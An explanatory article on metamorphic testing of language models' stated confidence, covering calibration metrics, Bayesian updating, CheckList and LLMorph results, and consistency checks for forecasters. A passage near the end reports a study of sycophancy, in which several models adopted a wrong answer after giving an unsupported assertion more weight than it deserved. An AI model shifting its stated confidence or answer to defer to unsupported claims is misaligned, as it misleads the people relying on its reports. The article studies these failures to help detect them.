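# Metamorphic testing of language models' stated confidence under conversational changes that carry no evidence

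## Stated confidence and the difficulty of checking it

A language model's stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty it reports, in figures or in words, when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. Much of the research literature calls this verbalized confidence. People may use it to decide whether to look up a fact, and software may use it to decide which answers to pass to a human. With metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, a tester can examine stated confidence without knowing whether the answer is right. The tester changes the conversation in a way that should not affect the model's confidence, then checks whether the stated confidence changes.

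Suppose a guidebook writer asks a model what year the Corinth Canal opened. The model answers 1893 and gives its confidence as 70%. The writer replies that she is going to make coffee. When she returns, she asks again how confident the model is in 1893, and it gives 85%.

The writer's mention of coffee gave the model no new evidence about the Greek canal, so 70% and 85% can't both be the right probability. If 70% was right given what the model had to go on, 85% is too high. If 85% was right, perhaps because a second pass came closer to the correct figure, 70% was too low. We can't tell from the two figures alone which one to distrust. This is also a practical problem for the writer. If she prints any answer above 80% without checking it, whether she checks the date depends on whether she mentioned coffee.

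The fifteen-point jump is a hypothetical example. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, adding an empty exchange to guessing games for four open-weight models. Average stated confidence rose or fell by at most about five points. Confidence on single questions may have changed more, since rises and falls cancel in an average.

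### Asking for the number, and what else goes by the name of confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence along with its answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ended every multiple-choice question by asking for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Other researchers ask for it in a separate step. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) let the model answer and then asked it to score that answer from 0 to 99. A separate step suits testing because the experimenter can hold the answer fixed and change only the text around the request.

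Models can state their confidence in words instead of numbers, but the two may not agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels running from certainty to no idea. The rank correlation between number and label was 0.126, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The numbers did little to distinguish between answers, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or above. Another format offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had reported 90 or more. These models have at most seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current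 standards, so the 0.126 shouldn't be assumed to hold for frontier systems. It is still evidence against the idea that a model has a single level of confidence that any format will reveal.

Researchers also use "confidence" for quantities that the model never writes down. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of the letter the model chose, which is called the answer-token likelihood. Many commercial systems don't expose these probabilities. In a free-form answer, the likelihood also reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact.

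To compute P(True), one shows the model its finished answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the token for "true". The name is used loosely, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a number that the model writes in a second call, which is stated confidence in the sense used above. Agreement among repeated samples needs no self-assessment. One asks the same question many times, for example twenty, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of replies that match the answer being scored.

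All of this predates 2025. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with the true-or-false probe and cites papers from 2023 for sampling. It also cites Tian and colleagues (2023) for the finding that, in models trained on human feedback, directly stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

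A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%. If four of the first five and two of the second five are correct, its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, both below its stated confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, each covering half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. With real data, the result depends somewhat on the choice of group boundaries.

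The Brier score can be calculated without grouping the answers. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, or 0.225 per answer. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

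AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Confidence assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

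Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers and reports 60% confidence in each. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of exactly 0. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its stated confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check, because it is the same for all ten.

On *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level proof problems in theoretical computer science, an external checker accepted around 2% of the proofs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The model's calibration error was also around 2%, by a measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Uniformly low confidence would produce that score even if the model could not tell which of its proofs were correct.

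The opposite combination also occurs, in which stated probabilities are badly calibrated but still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Across 87 problems the average forecast was 0.617, but the model settled nine, a rate of 0.103. ECE was very poor at 0.513, yet AUROC was 0.714. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they differ from confidence in a given answer.

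### How well stated confidence does now

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. A guesser who picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, even though it was among the more recent models tested.

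Calibration is just as uneven among newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models finance and insurance questions with only the relevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, but 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 put 97 answers in that band, averaging 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, an exam that combines text and images, and found all of them overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Calibration is worst on very hard questions, though less so than before. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, calibration errors were above 80 points at first publication,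 and the top entry now has an error of 39 with 54.8% accuracy.

Other signals can be more useful than stated confidence, depending on the models and the task. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with answer-token likelihood in four models that answered without extended reasoning. Likelihood separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that small models reported confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities.

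Meyer and colleagues got a much more favorable result for stated confidence when they tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The stated number reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. In six of the 17 errors, all three extra samples repeated the same mistake, so agreement could not reveal it. Ghosh and colleagues found agreement more informative, but they drew ten samples rather than three and tested far weaker models. Neither result establishes which signal is better for a current frontier model on hard questions, but together they show that a finding about one signal can't be assumed to hold for another.

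### What these scores cannot see

Each of these measures depends on y, whether the answer was right, so mistakes in grading distort the assessment of confidence. Meyer and colleagues checked their automatic grading by hand and found that it had marked several correct answers wrong, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Such errors make a model appear overconfident. Sánchez found the same problem on a larger scale. When the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, 72% of the wrong answers from six models came with a confidence of 80 or more, but after a provisional regrading the share was about 50%. Many of the questions for which a confidence figure would be most useful have no answer key.

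Even with a reliable answer key, calibration scores can stay the same when a model's confidence in individual answers changes, because calibration is a property of a collection of answers. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, giving 60% confidence to 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 80% to the other 50, of which 40 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Suppose that adding small talk to each conversation moves ten answers from 60% to 80% and ten others from 80% to 60%, and that seven answers in each set of ten are right. Both groups still have the same size and the same number of right answers, so ECE, Brier score and AUROC are unchanged, even though confidence in one answer in five has moved by twenty points in response to text that carries no evidence.

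Shifts in stated confidence may be small, but they can still change decisions that depend on a threshold. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. They did not repeat the identical request for comparison, so some of that change may be random.

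Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, showed by simulation that ECE and AUROC can miss a different problem. A confidence score that reflected only how hard each question was, and ignored which answer the model had given, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration separately at each turn of a conversation, which gives more detail but still requires the right answers. The 70% and the 85% can be compared without knowing the right answer. A rule that the two should match is a metamorphic relation, a constraint on how outputs relate to one another whatever the correct output may be.

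### How far a message should move the number

Such a rule needs a standard for when a change is warranted, and probability theory supplies one. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A confidence of 70% is 0.7/0.3, or odds of 7 to 3. The likelihood ratio of a message is the probability of receiving it if the answer is right, divided by the probability of receiving it if the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule then comes down to one multiplication:

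odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

Suppose the writer, instead of making coffee, reports that a friend remembers the year as 1893. Suppose also that the friend would name 1893 with probability 0.6 if it is the right year, and with probability 0.2 if it is a mistake that people repeat. The likelihood ratio is 3, so odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 1, and the confidence should rise from 70% to 87.5%.

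The writer of the coffee message was as likely to want coffee whether the canal opened in 1893 or in some other year, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 7 to 3. The model's move from 70% to 85% raised the odds to 17 to 3, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. It moved nearly as far as it should have for the friend.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 70% are ln(7/3), or 0.85. The friend's report adds ln 3, or 1.10, and the sum of 1.95 corresponds to 87.5%. The same report from a second friend, equally reliable and remembering independently, would add another 1.10 and raise the confidence to about 95%.

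Log-odds also distinguish changes that look equal in percentage points. A move from 70% to 85% is a change of 0.89 in log-odds, while a move from 84% to 99%, also fifteen points, is a change of 2.94. To justify the second move, a message would have to be nearly nineteen times as probable if the answer were right as if it were wrong.

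## Metamorphic testing, from numerical programs to language models

The comparison between 70% and 85% follows a method that software engineers developed for programs whose output they couldn't check. Testers ordinarily run a program on chosen inputs and compare each output with the correct one, which comes from a test oracle such as a table, an older program or an expert. Many programs have no oracle, or only one that is impractical to consult, and this is called the oracle problem. For example, if a program finds the shortest route through a large road network, anyone can confirm that the roads on the route exist, but confirming that no shorter route exists means solving the original problem again.

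In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running a program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs relate as they should. For example, on a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a. If a route-finding program reports 34 kilometers in one direction and 36 in the other, at least one figure is wrong.

They also wanted to get more out of tests that a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, it returns the correct solution, and substituting that solution back into the equations confirms it. If the tester swaps the second and third equations, which does not change the solution, the program reports that no solution exists. The fault was present in the first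 run, but the original order did not expose it.

### What a relation can reveal

A common textbook example uses the identity sin x = sin(π − x). Suppose a program has to compute the sine of 1.234 radians and the tester has no table of sines. The related input is π − 1.234, or about 1.9076. Suppose the programmer used only the first three terms of a series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. The program returns 0.9447 for the first input and 0.9612 for the second. The gap is too large to be rounding error, so the program has a fault. The tester can conclude this without knowing that the correct value is 0.9438 and that both outputs are wrong.

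A program that returned 0.5 for every input would pass the same test, and so would one that returned twice the sine. Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. The same holds for stated confidence. A model that reports 60% for every answer is unaffected by irrelevant remarks, but it also keeps reporting 60% when it has good reason to change.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) define a metamorphic relation as an input relation that implies an output relation:

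Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the program or model. In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The source input is x₁, and the follow-up input is x₂, which the tester derives from x₁. In the canal example, the source input is the conversation up to the first request for confidence, and the follow-up input is the same conversation with the remark about coffee and a second request added. The output relation requires the two stated confidences to agree within some tolerance.

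The output relation doesn't have to be equality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, give an example from web search. Suppose a keyword search returns pages from several countries, including a few on Australian sites. If the tester repeats the search restricted to Australian sites, those pages should all appear again. The tester can't write this follow-up in advance, because the choice of country depends on the first results. Many tests of stated confidence work the same way. For example, the tester can't ask how sure the model is of 1893 until the model has answered 1893.

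### Running a test and judging a failure

A test starts with a relation and a set of source inputs, which don't need known answers. The tester transforms each source input into a follow-up, runs the model on both and compares the outputs. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The relation is that extra spaces in the input shouldn't change the answer. The source input contains the statement that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, followed by the question of what geological features glaciers form. The model has to answer from this information alone, or reply "unknown" if it can't.

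GPT-4o replied "unknown" to the source input. The testing software then inserted spaces at random into that input and sent the result to the model, which replied "cirque". The replies differed, so the software reported a violation.

Someone still has to judge whether a violation is a fault in the model. In this example it is, because the sentence is about where glaciers form, not what they form. A violation can also be a false alarm, if the transformation changed the meaning of the input or the comparison treated two equivalent replies as different. These problems rarely arise with a numerical program, because π − x is an exact transformation and equality of numbers is an exact comparison. No procedure for paraphrasing a sentence is guaranteed to preserve its meaning exactly.

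Stated confidence falls between numerical programs and other language model outputs. Two percentages are as easy to compare as two sines, so the mistakes that remain are mostly in transforming the input.

### Invariance and direction

Metamorphic testing reached language software partly through CheckList, a method and tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. They argued that accuracy on held-out examples often overestimates how well a language model performs. CheckList has three types of test (summarized in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behavior. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should move the prediction as specified. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, the last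 two types follow the idea of metamorphic testing, since they check outputs against each other rather than against a correct answer.

A team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis model, which classifies text as positive or negative, found new bugs with CheckList even though they had already tested the model extensively. In a second user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

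For stated confidence, a tester needs both invariance and directional relations. The model that always reports 60% passes every invariance test, but it fails a directional test in which the guidebook writer says that a friend remembers the year as 1893, which should raise the model's confidence. A model whose confidence rises after any message passes that test but fails the invariance test with the coffee. Running both tests on the same question shows whether the model responds to the evidence or just to another turn in the conversation.

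A directional relation also requires less information than a calculation with Bayes' rule. The rise from 70% to 87.5% depended on an assumed likelihood ratio of 3. In practice the tester rarely knows the ratio, but may have good reason to think it is above 1. The tester can then require confidence to rise without specifying by how much.

### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues studied how metamorphic testing performs on language models at scale. They reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated explicit metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 relations from them. They implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMorph and applied these to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all of which are far behind current models. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two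 people or things in a text.

The outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of 561,267 tests. The violation rate varied more between relations, from 0% to 80%, than between models, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them genuine faults. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ.

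The false alarms came most often from the transformation. One follow-up was supposed to add a harmless misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" but changed "capital" to "apitpul." Other false alarms came from the software that compared the replies. Asked how Charles I and Charles II are related, a model might reply "son" once and "successor" the next time. Both are acceptable, but the software flagged them as inconsistent.

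Because the datasets came with correct answers, the researchers could also check how many errors the method missed. In about 27% of tests the source answer was wrong but the outputs satisfied the relation, and in about 10% it was wrong and they violated it. The method therefore flagged only about a quarter of the tests with a wrong source answer. A model that makes a mistake on the source input often repeats it on the follow-up, and consistent mistakes satisfy an invariance relation. In another 11% of tests the source answer was right but the outputs violated the relation. Some of these are false alarms, but others are faults that a test with labeled source inputs would have missed.

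Random variation is a further difficulty. In one of the 36 relations, the same input goes to the model twice and the outputs should match. They failed to match in 10% of 11,206 tests. The failure rate was 11% when the software added an irrelevant sentence to the end of the input, 14% when it shuffled the sentences and 17% when it paraphrased the text. We can't simply subtract 10 points from each rate, since the mix of tasks varied. Still, a tester who saw only the 11% might blame the irrelevant sentence for failures that mostly would have happened without it.

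The authors reran the 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that random variation isn't a major concern. That conclusion seems too generous, because 38% of the reported failures occurred in half the runs or fewer.

Rerunning doesn't remove every false alarm either. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. This makes sense because the follow-up's altered meaning is the same in every run. Rerunning helps with randomness, but the tester has to check the follow-up's text separately.

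### Checking the follow-up

One way to check that a transformation preserves a text's meaning is to test for entailment. A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts mean the same only if each entails the other, so the check has to run in both directions. "The acting was superb but the plot was weak" entails "the acting was superb", so a one-way check would let the transformation delete half the review.

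In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) therefore required entailment both ways. A separate model estimates the probability that the source text x entails the follow-up x′, and the probability that x′ entails x. The score is the lower of the two:

score(x, x′) = min[P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)]

They kept a follow-up only if this score was above 0.08 and a second check found that the text hadn't become much less fluent. In one experiment, deleting the word that most influenced a small classifier's verdict on a film review changed the verdict in 17.57% of cases. The figure dropped to 1.71% when they counted only follow-ups that passed both checks, so around nine in ten apparent failures had come from text that was no longer a fair test.

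Human annotators judged that the original label was still correct for 94.7% of the follow-ups the entailment check accepted. They also judged many of the rejected follow-ups valid, so the check discards usable tests. This loss is acceptable when the goal is to find genuine faults.

These results don't carry over directly to stated confidence. The models were classifiers with at most half a billion parameters, and the follow-ups only had to preserve a label. Replacing "superb" with "good" leaves a review positive, but it would justify changing the probability that the reviewer recommends the film. The cutoff of 0.08 is also very low. One published example changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and scores 0.65, well above the cutoff. A tester who wants confidence to stay within a few points needs a much stricter standard.

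For added turns, the tester needs to know whether the added text bears on the answer. Two-way entailment is the wrong test for this. The question about the canal doesn't entail that the writer is going to make coffee, so a follow-up that adds this remark fails in one direction, however irrelevant the remark is.

Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, discount doubtful follow-ups instead of rejecting them. They multiply each transformation's failure rate by a measure of the changed text's similarity to the original. In their example, a mild set of typos has a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87, for a score of 0.29. A severe set that leaves the text barely readable has a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, for a score of 0.07. The score is useful for ranking transformations, but not for establishing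 that any particular failure is genuine.

### From labels to probabilities

Most of the relations above concern a label or a short answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested numerical judgments that people can't easily verify, and they describe their approach as an instance of metamorphic testing. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a relation between the inputs guarantees a relation between the correct answers, a model whose outputs break the second relation is wrong about at least one input.

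The first system tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays chess far better than any human but still rates equivalent positions inconsistently. Its ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. But doing so changed the engine's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. The engine ran deterministically, so random variation can't explain these changes. Letting it search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but didn't eliminate them.

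They also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using directional relations as well as invariances. For example, the predicted world record for the 100 meters shouldn't get slower from one year to the next, because a record stands until someone beats it. The forecasts violated such relations too.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this work to ten relations between probabilities. The simplest are that an event and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, and that two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. Another concerns evidence that the forecaster hasn't seen yet. If F(P) is the probability of an event P, and Q is something the forecaster might learn, then

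F(P) = F(P | Q) × F(Q) + F(P | not Q) × (1 − F(Q))

A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would hold after learning the truth about Q, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So a forecaster can't expect every possible answer to make it more confident. If a model would go from 70% to 85% after every possible reply from the writer, it should have said 85% from the start.

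To measure the size of a violation, they treat the probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency without risk. Under their pricing rule, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to r gains ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A negative gain is a loss. In the canal example, the trader finds the same claim priced at 0.70 and at 0.85, and moves both prices to 0.784. If the canal did open in 1893, the trader gains 0.114 on the first price and loses 0.080 on the second. If it didn't, the trader loses 0.330 and gains 0.363. Either way the profit is about 0.033. For two probabilities p and q of the same claim, the guaranteed profit is

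−2 ln[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. For a reworded question, that threshold corresponds to a move from 50% to 60%. The canal example fails by a wide margin. A move from 84% to 99%, also fifteen points, would give a profit of about 0.099, three times that of the canal example, in line with its larger change in log-odds. The threshold allows small differences between runs, which Paleka and colleagues don't consider a reason to dismiss a forecaster.

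They then tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They built forecasters from eight models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them about events after the models' training data ended. Forecasters with fewer and smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some relations, including one on conditional probabilities, but other relations were of little use for predicting accuracy. The analysis left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

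That correlation across forecasters is encouraging for anyone who needs to compare models before the correct answers are known. But it doesn't establish that, within one model, the answers with the most unstable confidence are the most likely to be wrong.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the probabilities until they are consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the relations they had optimized for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Better forecasters may be more consistent because they know more, and adjusting a model's probabilities to agree doesn't give it new knowledge.

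### Tests of conversations

Paleka and colleagues asked the model each question separately. In a conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier answer, the confidence it gave and everything the user has said since. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 studies available by the end of April 2026 and found that most work on testing language models still deals with single prompts or isolated outputs.

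They do describe several tools for dialogue. Mortar shuffles, removes or duplicates whole rounds of a conversation and checks how the answers respond. Some of these changes preserve the relevant context and others alter it, so the answer should stay the same in some tests and change in others. Sensei runs conversations between simulated users and a chatbot, and checks relations that the tester has specified across several turns. Both tools test whether a system answers or behaves correctly. In the survey, confidence is mainly something to compute from metamorphic tests, by measuring how often a model gives the same label to reworded inputs, rather than a number whose stability is tested.

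Zheng and colleagues also regard single runs as weak evidence, so they recommend running each test repeatedly and comparing the distributions of outputs. AgentAssay, one of the tools they cover, can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, which suits tests of stated confidence because the number moves a few points from run to run.

The survey doesn't describe a suite that tests stated confidence under rewording, lengthening, reordering and repetition together, but the catalog of 191 relations includes similar changes individually. They include paraphrasing a text, adding irrelevant sentences, reversing the order of sentences in a passage and giving the same input twice, and in each case the output should stay the same. That is often a safe assumption when the output is a label, such as a fake-news detector's verdict on an article it is given twice. Whether repetition should change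 stated confidence depends on where the repetition comes from, since a second friend who independently remembers 1893 provides new evidence but may use exactly the same words as the first.

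## When a conversational change carries no evidence

If the guidebook writer accidentally pastes her friend's message about 1893 into the conversation twice, the second copy gives the model no new evidence, even though a second friend's report might look just the same. We therefore can't tell from the text of a change alone whether it is evidence, because that depends on its likelihood ratio.

Let H be the claim that the answer is right, E everything the model already has to go on, and C the change to the conversation. C is evidence-free for H, given E, when

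P(C | H, E) = P(C | not H, E)

A message that carries no evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so under Bayes' rule a confidence of 70% stays at 70%. Few real messages have a ratio of exactly 1, but a ratio close to 1 should change confidence only slightly. A ratio of 0.9 takes odds of 2.33 down to 2.1, which is a confidence of about 68%, and it can't lower any starting confidence by more than about 2.6 points. A test that tolerates a difference of five points in either direction therefore allows for any ratio between about 0.82 and 1.22.

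The condition "given E" is easy to overlook. Suppose the writer mentions that her friend used to pilot boats through the canal. By itself this has no bearing on the year, but if the friend has already given the year as 1893, it makes that report more trustworthy and is therefore evidence. A tester has to check filler against the rest of the conversation as well as against the question.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) makes an "irrelevance assumption" that a piece of evidence is irrelevant to a claim if and only if the claim has the same probability with it as without it. This condition is equivalent to the one stated with likelihoods for any confidence strictly between 0 and 100%. The likelihood version is more useful for designing a test, because the tester can estimate when people would send a message without first knowing how confident the model ought to be.

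### Who sends the message, and when

Some messages look empty but are informative because of the circumstances in which people send them. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, use the Monty Hall puzzle to illustrate the general problem. A car is behind one of three doors, and a game show contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. The contestant may mistakenly conclude that door 1 now has a probability of 1/2 because two doors remain.

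Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host always opens another door that hides a goat, choosing at random if there are two. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If it isn't, the car is equally likely to be behind door 2, in which case he always opens door 3, or behind door 3, in which case he never does, so he again opens door 3 half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the car is behind door 1 stays at 1/3.

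Suppose instead that the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. The probability of this is 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and 1/4 if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so the odds that the car is behind door 1 rise from 1:2 to even, and 1/2 is correct after all. The contestant sees the same thing in both versions, but the answers differ because the host follows a different protocol, or rule for deciding what to show.

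Users also follow protocols, although nobody writes them down. Even the coffee test isn't entirely free of evidence, because the writer asks for the confidence a second time, and some people ask again because they have begun to doubt the answer. If the writer would ask again after 30% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones, the likelihood ratio of right to wrong is 0.9, so a fall in confidence from 70% to 68% would be reasonable but a rise to 85% would not.

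If a test script sends the same message after every answer, even "I think that's wrong," the message is equally probable whether the answer is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 for the tester. But the model cannot know that it is talking to a script, so it may still have reason to treat the message as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a model's revision by the support available to it at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By the same reasoning, the tester should ask what evidence the message would provide if an ordinary user sent it.

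Current models take the source of a claim into account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad attributed the same wrong answer to different sources and tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The models adopted the answer far more often from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated track record improved. Bayes' rule requires some of this sensitivity. Shapira and colleagues describe the fault as giving an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

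A speaker's choice of words can also be informative. In one experiment, people gave higher ratings to beef labeled 75% lean than to beef labeled 25% fat. Psychologists have usually taken such results as proof of irrationality, since the two labels state the same fact. In *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie point out that speakers tend to describe things by whatever stands out about them. People are more likely to describe a research team's record as a success rate when the team is generally impressive than when a weak team has the same record. The descriptions are logically equivalent but not "information equivalent," because a listener can infer something from the speaker's choice.

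The same could happen with a request for confidence. The answers to "How sure are you that it was 1893?" and "How likely is it that 1893 is wrong?" must add up to 100%, but a user who chooses the second question may have just seen a different date. As Sher and McKenzie note, one can usually check by inspection whether two wordings are logically equivalent, but one has to study how people use them to find out whether they carry the same information.

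### More thought about the same facts

Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. No real reasoner has this property, which is called logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the claim about the digit is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, then move to 0 or 100% when a computer prints the digit.

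A model may be in a similar position with ordinary facts. Suppose it is 70% confident in 1893 because of a vague association, but could also recall that work on the canal began in 1882 and took eleven years. If it combines those two facts only when the writer comes back, a rise to 85% is reasonable, because the added confidence is based on the calculation and the remark about coffee only prompted it.

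In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models reason about a case, split the run into separate branches, and measured how closely the branches' judgments agreed. They conclude that models' beliefs change meaningfully during deliberation. So when a model can reason between two requests, a difference in its stated confidence isn't enough to show that the added remark caused the change. The tester needs a comparison in which the model has the same opportunity to reason but doesn't see the remark.

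### A different claim under the same name

Two confidence figures can also differ because they concern different claims. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, asks when a rational person may judge one thing differently under two descriptions. Her example is a history student who admires Cicero's speeches but thinks little of Tully's. The student isn't incoherent, because he doesn't know that both names refer to the same man. But ignorance isn't always an excuse. A shopper who would rate the fit of a dress higher when it is called "the Givenchy one" than when it is called "the yellow one" has no justification, even if she doesn't know they are the same dress, because the brand has no bearing on the fit.

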